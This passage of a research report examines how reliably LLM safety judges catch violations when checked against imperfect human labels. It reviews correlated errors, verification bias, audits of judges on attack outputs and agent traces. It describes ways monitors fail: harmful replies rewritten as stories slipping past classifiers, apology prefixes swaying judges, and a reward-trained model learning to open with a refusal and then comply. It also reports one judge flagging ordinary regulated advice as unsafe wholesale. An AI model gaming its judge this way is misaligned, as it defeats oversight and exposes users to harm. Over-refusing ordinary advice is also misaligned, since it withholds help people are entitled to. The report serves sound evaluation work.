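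Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians, O and G, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. O found 52% appropriate, Afrasyab 54% and G 70%. O and G agreed on 74% of the replies (kappa 0.47). Four model judges each found between 66% and 84% of the same replies appropriate. All four were clearly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G.

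In the terms used here, O found 24 violations and G found 15. The published error counts show how each judge does against each clinician:

| Judge | Agreement with O | O's 24 violations caught | Agreement with G | G's 15 violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 7 | 78% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64% | 8 | 78% | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 15 | 76% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 70% | 7 |

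A team that used O as its standard would choose Grok 4.3 and see that GPT-5.5 had missed 17 of 24 violations. If it instead used G and looked only at agreement, it would rank the same judges with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 slightly ahead. The difference between 76% and 78% is a single reply, so G's labels can't really separate the top three judges, while O's labels make the choice much clearer.

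Adding Afrasyab's ratings doesn't settle whether clinician O or clinician G is right. Afrasyab agreed with O on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority label mostly matches O's. If the third rater had agreed with G instead, the majority label would have matched G's, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have agreed with it more often. Afrasyab discloses a conflict of interest and so treats the two outside clinicians as the main standard.

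Some of the disagreement could come from badly made test items. The automatic deletion often cut a message off in the middle of a word, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable or asked only for help with rewriting. Afrasyab also looked at just the 28 replies to clinical questions that really were missing important information. O found 46% of those replies appropriate and G found 68%, so the gap between the clinicians was slightly wider on these items. They may have read the criterion differently, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

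## What happens when judges and reviewers make the same mistakes?

How much reviewers' mistakes distort a validation depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes. If only one of them gets an item wrong, they disagree and somebody may look into it, but a shared mistake counts as agreement. Two raters' errors are correlated when they fall on the same items more often than independent errors would.

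Medical researchers have worked out the math for this problem because they often have to check a new test against an imperfect older one.

### Two ways to be wrong together

Let *p* be the prevalence of violations, *j* and *h* the sensitivities of the judge and the human, and *f* and *g* their false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent, both flag a given violation with probability *jh* and a given safe output with probability *fg*. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* models dependence between two tests by adding a covariance to each product, written here as *c*₁ for violations and *c*₀ for safe outputs.

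The judge's apparent sensitivity is the share of human flags that it repeats, so

apparent sensitivity = [*p*(*jh* + *c*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*fg* + *c*₀)] ÷ [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*g*]

A positive *c*₁ means the raters tend to catch the same violations, and therefore to miss the same ones. It raises the probability that both miss a violation by *c*₁, to (1 − *j*)(1 − *h*) + *c*₁. A positive *c*₀ means they tend to raise the same false alarms. When violations are rare, *c*₀ has nearly all the weight in the formula, so the judge's apparent ability to catch violations depends mostly on how it labels safe outputs.

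Suppose the reviewers and the judge check 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are violations. The reviewers have a sensitivity of 70%, about the same as the radiologists in the clinic, and a specificity of 99%. The judge has a sensitivity of 50% and the same specificity. They catch violations independently, so both catch the same 35. The reviewers flag 1,069 outputs, of which 999 are false alarms. The judge also raises 999 false alarms. The table shows what happens as more of these fall on the same outputs as the reviewers' false alarms.

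| False alarms that both raise | Outputs that both flag | Apparent sensitivity | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 45 | 4.2% | 97.97% | 0.03 |
| 500 (about half) | 535 | 50.0% | 98.95% | 0.50 |
| 999 (all) | 1,034 | 96.7% | 99.95% | 0.98 |

The judge misses half of all violations in every row. A researcher who trusted the human labels would call it useless in the first row and nearly perfect in the last. The last row is an extreme case for illustration, since no judge repeats all of its reviewers' false alarms. In the middle row, the researcher gets the right answer only by luck, because 500 of the 535 flags that the judge and reviewers share are false alarms.

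Ordinary mistakes could produce the middle row. Suppose 2% of safe outputs contain alarming words, such as "kill" in advice on closing a frozen computer program. If each rater independently flags a random half of those outputs and no other safe ones, each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and shares half of its false alarms with the other.

### Shared errors don't always flatter the judge

A judge can be more accurate than it looks even when its errors are correlated with the reviewers' errors. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that positively correlated errors raise agreement between a test and its reference standard, but the test's estimated accuracy can still be too low.

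The example has two tests with moderate positive dependence, whose sensitivities and specificities are all 0.8. The table applies it to a judge and a reviewer, with "moderate" defined as half the largest possible covariance. The true value is 80% throughout.

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity, independent errors | Apparent sensitivity, moderate dependence | Apparent specificity, moderate dependence |
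|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.3% | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 38.5% | 69.2% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 89.2% | 69.2% |

Correlated errors raise agreement from 68% to 84% at every prevalence. They also raise apparent sensitivity in every row. But at low prevalence, apparent sensitivity is far too low to begin with, because most of the reviewer's flags are false alarms that a good judge should not repeat. With these numbers and correlated errors, apparent sensitivity is too low when prevalence is below one third and too high when it is above. Apparent specificity shows the opposite pattern.

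A team that knows its reviewers and its judge share errors still can't tell whether its sensitivity estimate is too high or too low. To tell, it would also need to know the prevalence, both raters' true error rates and the two covariances between their errors, and it usually knows none of them.

Statistical formulas can correct for a reference standard with known error rates. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them in simulations. When errors were independent, the better one recovered the true values, although at prevalences below 10% it sometimes gave impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 100%. When errors were dependent, both failed unless the covariance was close to zero.

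When violations are rare, the correlation between the raters' false alarms has to be very close to zero for the better formula to work. Applied to the first row of the 100,000 outputs, where the raters share 10 false alarms, the formula correctly turns an apparent sensitivity of 4.2% into 50%. If they share 38 instead, it gives about 90%, even though the 28 extra shared false alarms correspond to a correlation of only 0.03. If they share 500, it gives 760%, which is impossible, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong.

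### Misses that leave no disagreement

A balanced sample largely removes the distortion caused by shared false alarms. Suppose the same judge and reviewers label 500 violations and 500 safe outputs, and the reviewers flag 350 of the violations and 5 of the safe outputs. If the judge and reviewers miss violations independently, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 49% if it flags none of those 5 safe outputs and 51% if it flags all of them, both close to the true 50%.

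Shared misses then become the main danger. In the worst case, the reviewers catch everything that the judge catches. The number of violations that both miss doubles from 75 to 150, yet the judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 70%. This happens because the human labels mark as violations only what reviewers recognised, which leaves most of the judge's hardest cases out of the test.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a similar example from medicine. A new test finds 80% of typhoid cases, and researchers check it against an older test that finds only half of them but never gives a false positive. If the two tests' results are independent among people with typhoid, the new test correctly appears to find 80% of cases, but if those results have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to find 96%.

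Careful teams often review the items on which the judge and human disagree, which finds many mistakes but can't find violations that both missed. Suppose a specialist rechecks every output that either rater flagged and labels each one correctly. If the raters' misses are independent, together they find 85% of the violations, and the judge appears to catch 59% when measured against only those found. In the worst case, they find 70%, and the judge appears to catch 71%. In both cases the judge catches only 50% of all violations, and the team can find the ones both raters missed only by examining outputs that both passed.

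Real moderation systems leave some unsafe content unflagged. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) studied the social network Bluesky, which uses both people and software to moderate posts. The researchers labelled a random sample of posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's own categories. Bluesky's records of flagged posts would not have revealed these unsafe posts. However, the 2.7% figure doesn't directly measure how often people and software make the same mistakes, because probably no moderator read most of those posts.

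### Where shared errors come from

A judge trained on reviewers' verdicts learns whatever predicts those verdicts, including the reviewers' consistent mistakes. If the reviewers pass dangerous chemistry whenever it is written in dry technical language, the judge will probably learn to pass it too. If the same reviewers then label the validation sample, repeating their mistake raises the judge's agreement score.

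A shared rubric can also lead the judge and human reviewers to make the same mistakes, even without any training. Both may miss a harm that the rubric omits, or misclassify a borderline case because one of the rubric's examples does.

People and models also respond to some of the same surface features. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments in which appeals to authority and attractive formatting swayed both human and model judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo and human judges had a similar bias towards answers in certain positions, which was stronger in the humans when judges answered without reading any debate. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers gave short answers with several major factual errors almost the same accuracy score as short correct ones (955 and 963 on a chess-style rating scale), while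 experts usually spotted the errors. An automated judge that also overlooks factual errors would agree with the crowd workers but not with the experts.

Some cues sway automated judges but not human reviewers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites a finding that models mark answers down for expressing uncertainty and people don't, so comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels can expose that bias.

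Shared errors don't even require a shared bias, because some violations are simply harder to spot. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) analyses a hidden feature that changes the sensitivity of two tests, and shows that the covariance depends on the product of the two changes. If a share *q* of violations has the feature, then

*c*₁ = *q*(1 − *q*) × (change in judge's sensitivity) × (change in human's sensitivity)

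Suppose half of all violations are blunt and half are subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the blunt ones and 45% of the subtle ones, and the judge catches 80% and 20%. Their overall sensitivities are again 70% and 50%. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.075, so the share of violations that both miss is 22.5% instead of the 15% expected if their errors were independent, even though neither influenced the other.

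The same paper's simulations used a statistical model to estimate two tests' error rates from their pattern of agreement. Ignoring a hidden feature of moderate strength generally caused little bias in those estimates. That may hold for a disease that is fairly common among the people tested, but it is little reassurance when one output in 1,000 is a violation and a correlation of 0.03 can turn an estimate of 50% into 90%.

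### How often do models share errors with each other?

Researchers have measured shared errors between models much more thoroughly than those between models and people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025), the largest study, covers more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

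Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces its judge with a better one from another developer may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may still be correlated with the old judge's.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

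If the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "violation", two judges that are both wrong about an item must have given the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes can therefore be measured by how often judges are wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between errors for judges that choose the better of two answers. For three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the average correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons made for safety training. For five weaker open-weight judges given the same kind of prompt, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.29.

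A correlation of this size makes a panel of judges less useful than it looks. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth by

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Their main bank of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading judges together were equivalent to 1.4 on both sets. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

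These measurements can overstate how often judges make the same mistakes, because when a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error. This problem affects any judge validated against imperfect labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a benchmark are wrong, and two judges are actually right 97% of the time, with independent errors. Each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.59. These figures are very close to the 92% and 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues report for the leading judges on RewardBench. They tested the effect of random label errors and found it small, but only for the weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels have little effect. Some of the best judges' shared "errors" may therefore be correct answers marked wrong by a bad label.

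The same doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared ordinary language model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Despite this difference in design, when Jev was confidently wrong by the human labels, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, against an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. On graded scales, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels, though Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels could cause this.

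Older and simpler models may provide more independent checks. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared errors in labelling political texts. On one dataset, pairs of generative models shared 52% of the errors that either made. Their overlap with RoBERTa, an older kind of classifier, was 24% to 27% on the tasks compared.

### How often do people and models err together?

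The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tests of whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. At least three people recruited online answered each item without help, and their most common answer became the human verdict. The models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same items.

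People were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of items, but the published figures imply that both were wrong on 22%. On the held-out test items, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. People are therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, but still far from fully independent.

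The 0.41 figure can't go directly into the formula for apparent sensitivity because it combines misses with false alarms and pools eight tasks of different difficulty. Such pooling alone makes errors look correlated. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that models find hard, and accepted datasets with up to 10% of the reference labels wrong. Their raters were members of the public, so trained reviewers might share fewer errors with a model, or different ones.

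The overlap in mistakes varied widely between tasks. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Most adults know what is dangerous in a kitchen, which may explain the difference. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. A team therefore can't assume that a correlation found for one kind of violation holds for another.

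Evidence from other fields also suggests that people and models make some of the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people disagreed more often about answers on which two model judges also disagreed, which suggests that people and models find the same answers difficult. The two judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

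*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) found a more reassuring result. It tested language models on labelling tasks such as evaluating business proposals, and examined whether the setups that agreed best with people were more accurate or merely shared more human errors. It checked the setups on items that three experts had all labelled the same way, and concluded that the rankings reflected real accuracy. This is useful evidence for choosing a setup, but unanimous items tend to be the easy ones, and three experts can all make the same mistake.

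### Seeing the model's answer first

Reviewers sometimes see a model's verdict or explanation before giving their own, which saves time. Shi and colleagues measured how this affects errors. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence. In another, Gemini broke the task into steps and filled in its high-confidence answers, which people could edit.

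Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers, this fell to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the items that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

The published figures imply that people and Sonnet were both right or both wrong on about 72% of items when people had no help, and on about 82% when they did. With help, people's accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Anyone using agreement to validate the judge would have mistaken the rise in agreement for progress.

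The help also made people miss more violations. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's steps. Each version had different participants, and Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned them at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. But the drop on the models' own errors is large and appeared with both kinds of help.

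### When more agreement makes a wrong label look certain

A team that doubts a label can ask for another opinion, and then another. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when the extra reviewers, human or model, share a bias. Their model gives each review a strength *w*, which pulls the reviewer towards the truth, and a bias *d*, which pulls towards the current label whether or not it is right. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, a reviewer supports it with probability

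1 ÷ (1 + e^(*w* − *d*))

This is above one half whenever the bias influences reviews more than the truth does. Yang and colleagues prove that a team that treats such reviews as independent will then approach 100% confidence in the wrong label as reviews accumulate.

With *w* = 1 and *d* = 2, each biased reviewer supports the wrong label with 73% probability. A team that ignores the bias multiplies its odds that this label is correct by about 2.7 for every supporting review and divides them by 2.7 for every opposing one. If the team starts at even odds, ten reviews with the expected split are enough to make it about 99% sure of the wrong label.

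Taking the bias into account prevents the false certainty but doesn't show whether the label is correct. At these settings, an unbiased reviewer supports a correct label with a probability of 73%, the same as a biased reviewer supporting a wrong one, so repeating the review can never distinguish the two cases. If the team starts at even odds and thinks there is a 30% chance that the bias is active, its confidence in the label settles at 70% however many reviews it collects. The team needs a different kind of evidence that the bias affects less.

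The proof assumes that the bias stays fixed from one review to the next. This sometimes holds in real data. On the deliberately tricky part of LLMBar, a benchmark for model judges, Yang and colleagues found that further judgments supported wrong initial choices 68.5% of the time and correct ones 68.8% of the time, so another supporting verdict was almost no evidence that the initial choice was correct. On another dataset, support was 17 percentage points higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, and extra reviews helped identify errors.

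Yang and colleagues also tested their method on 40 factual claims. For each claim, they gave the first two models the same background note, which was sometimes misleading. One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which is 21 September 1937, but the note gave 22 September. The first model rejected the initial label, which was correct, and the second replaced it with the wrong one. A third model, which had not received the note, looked up the date and restored the correct label.

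## What do judges miss when their misses are counted?

Developers usually measure a judge's agreement with people on outputs much like the ones they built it for. Several research teams have tested judges on other material, such as the same replies rewritten in a new style, replies that attackers got from a model, and records of an agent's work with a planted error.

### The same content in a new style

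In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) started with 100 chatbot replies, half of which a majority of three annotators had labelled harmful. They used a language model to rewrite each reply as a bullet list, as a news report and as a story. To check that the harm had survived, they had people label the new versions, and these labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. Four openly available judges then classified both the original replies and the rewritten versions.

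The stories caused the most misses:

| Judge | Misses (of 50), original | Misses, as a story | False alarms (of 50), original | False alarms, as a story | Agreement, original | Agreement, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 70% | 63% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 92% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 93% | 91% |

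The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% on ordinary replies to 36% on stories. Its agreement with people fell by only 8 percentage points, because it missed 12 more violations but raised 4 fewer false alarms. WildGuard's agreement barely changed, although its misses rose from one to six. A team that rechecked only agreement would probably have concluded that WildGuard handles stories as well as ordinary replies.

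With 50 violations, luck could explain much of a change from one miss to six, but it could hardly explain a change from six to 18. Changes in style didn't always make the judges worse. LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories, and all four judges did slightly better on bullet lists. All four are small models from 2024, so the exact numbers are weak evidence of how a large current model would do.

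The style of these stories changed the judges' verdicts much more than people's, even though nobody wrote the stories to mislead a judge. Messick called this kind of effect construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. Attackers can also fool judges deliberately.

### A safety judge or an apology detector?

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general-purpose models which of two replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs that trained annotators had already compared. The pairs covered self-harm, misinformation and three other subjects. The models agreed with the annotators 62% to 71% of the time.

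In one test, each model compared a reply with a copy that opened with an apology for being unable to answer. The rest of the text was identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most of the models rated the copy with the apology safer, and the apology shifted GPT-4 Turbo's preferences by up to 98%. Command R favored the original by 49 points, while Command R Plus rated nearly every pair a tie.

The 98% comes from an artificial comparison. In a more realistic test, the two replies came from different chatbots, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every reply from one of them. That chatbot's win rate then changed by at most 15 points. A shift of that size could still reverse the ranking of two chatbots with similar win rates.

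Agreement with human annotators poorly predicted which models the apology would sway. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by it but tied for the lowest agreement, 62%. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but favoured the apologetic copies by 66 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that a judge can agree with people for the wrong reason, and that the usual validation sample can't reveal it. Models tend to apologise when they refuse a request, so in most samples the safe replies are also the apologetic ones. Suppose a sample contains 50 violations, none with an apology, and 50 safe replies, of which 40 have one. A program that passes every reply with an apology and flags everything else would give these results:

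| | Violation | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology: program flags it | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Apology: program passes it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The program agrees with people 90% of the time, has a kappa of 0.80 and catches every violation, although it doesn't assess whether replies are safe. Only a harmful reply with an apology could reveal this, and the sample has none.

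Models do sometimes produce such replies. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to be safer, using WildGuard's verdicts as the reward. Late in training, a second model checking the replies found more harmful ones that WildGuard had confidently passed. Most of them opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. A third judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. No person checked the 310, so some may be harmless, but rewards from a judge that responds to refusals would encourage this kind of reply.

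Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three models into a panel that decided by majority vote. They chose the models partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

### An audit of flagged outputs

Attackers produce stranger text than a rewriting model does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human check of judges on such text, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests, and put them to four open-weight models using five methods, which ranged from simply asking to automated attacks. They compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3).

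On 2,746 outputs, balanced between harmful and harmless, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The audit gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. When the researchers simply asked for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but on up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for a violation didn't help, because harmful and harmless outputs received similar scores.

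Agreement between judges didn't guarantee a correct verdict either. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on these outputs would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

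The audit reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably in the right order, because the audit also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm.

The labels also measure how far the model tried to comply, rather than how dangerous its response was. Annotators could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run, and partial help with heavy caveats counted as harmful too. A judge that passed a recipe because it was useless would therefore be marked as missing a harmful response. If all four judges look for real harm and the annotators looked for compliance, some of the unanimous "errors" may come from this difference in definition.

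### Verification bias

The audit's main weakness as evidence about misses is that people labelled only the outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers screened all the outputs with StrongREJECT first because some attacks try a request up to 10,000 times and get mostly refusals. Labelling the unflagged outputs would have used up the budget on obviously safe text.

This creates verification bias, the distortion that occurs when a test's result decides which cases get checked against the standard. For example, if only patients with a positive screening test get a biopsy, doctors learn how many of the positives were false but not how many sick patients the test missed.

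Suppose a judge reads 100,000 outputs and flags 1,000, and people confirm 220 of the flags, about the same share as in the audit. The judge's precision is 22%. Its sensitivity is 100% if the other 99,000 outputs contain no violations, but only 22% if they contain 780, which is less than 1% of them. The labels on the flagged outputs would be the same in both cases. The audit can therefore show that StrongREJECT raised many false alarms, but it can't measure how many violations StrongREJECT missed.

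The selection also distorts the results for the other four judges. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the audit, so the set is full of hard cases. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 200 of 10,000 harmless outputs. If another judge flags half of those 200 and no others, its false-alarm rate is 50% in the audit but 1% overall. The audit also includes only violations that StrongREJECT had flagged. If judges tend to miss the same violations, the audit leaves out some of the hardest ones and makes the four judges look more sensitive than they are.

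This probably explains much of the gap between the HarmBench classifier's 83% agreement in the test by Eiras and colleagues and its near-chance results here. The "coin flip" describes how judges do only on outputs that another judge has already flagged.

The audit's evidence about false alarms is stronger, and it matters for red-teaming. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will record about ten successes even if every reply is harmless. In one comparison, the attack that relied on repeated attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

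Counting a judge's misses requires labels for the outputs it passed. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, compares seven judges with reference labels for 35,508 responses to rewritten requests. The judges caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe responses to requests rewritten in one way, and between 1.33% and 26.43% for another. The tested models also gave unsafe responses to these two kinds of request more often than to any other. A developer who relied on one of these judges could therefore conclude that a model was safest on the kinds of request where it was most often unsafe. Models helped produce the reference labels, and three experts audited only samples of them, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

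### Defects that never reached the gate

A judge can also notice a problem and still have no effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge scores each test conversation, and an automatic gate makes the final pass-or-fail decision. People also read the full transcripts for comparison.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none, because it passed every conversation. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the smaller batch is part of the larger one. If so, the two catches can't have come from the gate, but they may have come from the judge's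 scores, which also feed a separate log of failures.

The gate never read the judge's scores, so even a perfect judge would have left the result at 0 of 23. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule within a single turn. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

The judge's rubric was also too narrow. It scored the agent on understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the reply. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers eventually confirmed, including wrong cart contents and mishandled order confirmations, fitted none of these scores. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy, but the rubric had no score for safety, and the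 judge filed the problem under brand voice.

The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and these notes show what it noticed. It wrote one for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, but the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice, and none made the gate fail.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often detects the defect but the system discards the observation. The notes are better evidence that the system discards observations than that the model detects real defects. Nobody matched the notes to the defects that reviewers had confirmed, so some may be false alarms. Two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, for a combined total of 16 conversations (20%), while the judge wrote notes for 57% of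 its conversations. If the two sets are comparable, either the people missed most of the defects or most of the notes were wrong.

The number of defects the judge missed is therefore unknown. Some would have been hard to see from a single reply. For example, when a customer says "just confirm my order" after two questions about caffeine, a judge has to look several turns back to know which order the customer means.

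This evidence comes from one company's commercial product, with simulated customers and mostly ordinary ordering mistakes, and a single analyst established the 23 defects. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a monitor for weapons advice, but the wiring problem could occur in any system. Comparing the model's verdicts with human labels would not reveal it, because the fault lies in what happens to the verdicts afterwards.

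### Judges that see only the answer

When a judge evaluates an agent, its misses depend heavily on how much of the agent's work it is shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer support desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Because Mohammadi knew where each fault was, the labels didn't depend on a reviewer.

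Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply therefore received the same text for a faulty run as for the matching correct run. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults.

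The same model did far better when it had every step and instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it was still poor at checking the reply itself, catching only nine of the 50 runs in which Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the reply. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence, which the judge caught every time. The other three invented sentences appeared in 42 runs, and it caught one of them.

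*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same approach to agents that work with patient records. Six open-weight models judged 416 runs with a planted error, such as a wrong patient, a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't recognise errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record and were told to check each step, they caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct runs.

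MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, caught 78% of the errors overall, compared with 85% for the general model of the same size, and both wrongly flagged 3% of correct runs. But MedGemma missed four of nine overdoses in which the agent had ordered ten times the correct amount, while the other five judges missed none. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a hospital choosing between these judges would care more about the four missed overdoses than about the seven-point gap.

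Most of the judges had their lowest detection rate on errors where an agent misreported a value from the record. On average, the judges caught 49% of these errors, and a majority vote caught only 35%. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for calling a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had identified the problem, as with the ordering agent. Each time, it pointed out that the reported value contradicted the record and then passed the run anyway.

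Ghafouri used fixed rules to assign each error's severity, without review by clinicians. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. But this design counts misses directly, unlike an audit of flagged outputs.

### Advice that lacks a warning

A reply may also be a violation because of what it leaves out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on two kinds of request. GPT-4o-Mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as credit scores, visas and hiring, and 56 requests concerning violence, crime and other obvious harms. Six models then judged whether each answer was safe.

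| Kind of request (in English) | Average agreement between two judges | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence and other obvious harms | 92% | 0.60 |

One model may account for much of the chance-level agreement on regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged most of the answers in this category as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If one judge in six flagged 79% of the answers and the other five flagged none, pairs of judges would agree 74% of the time on average.

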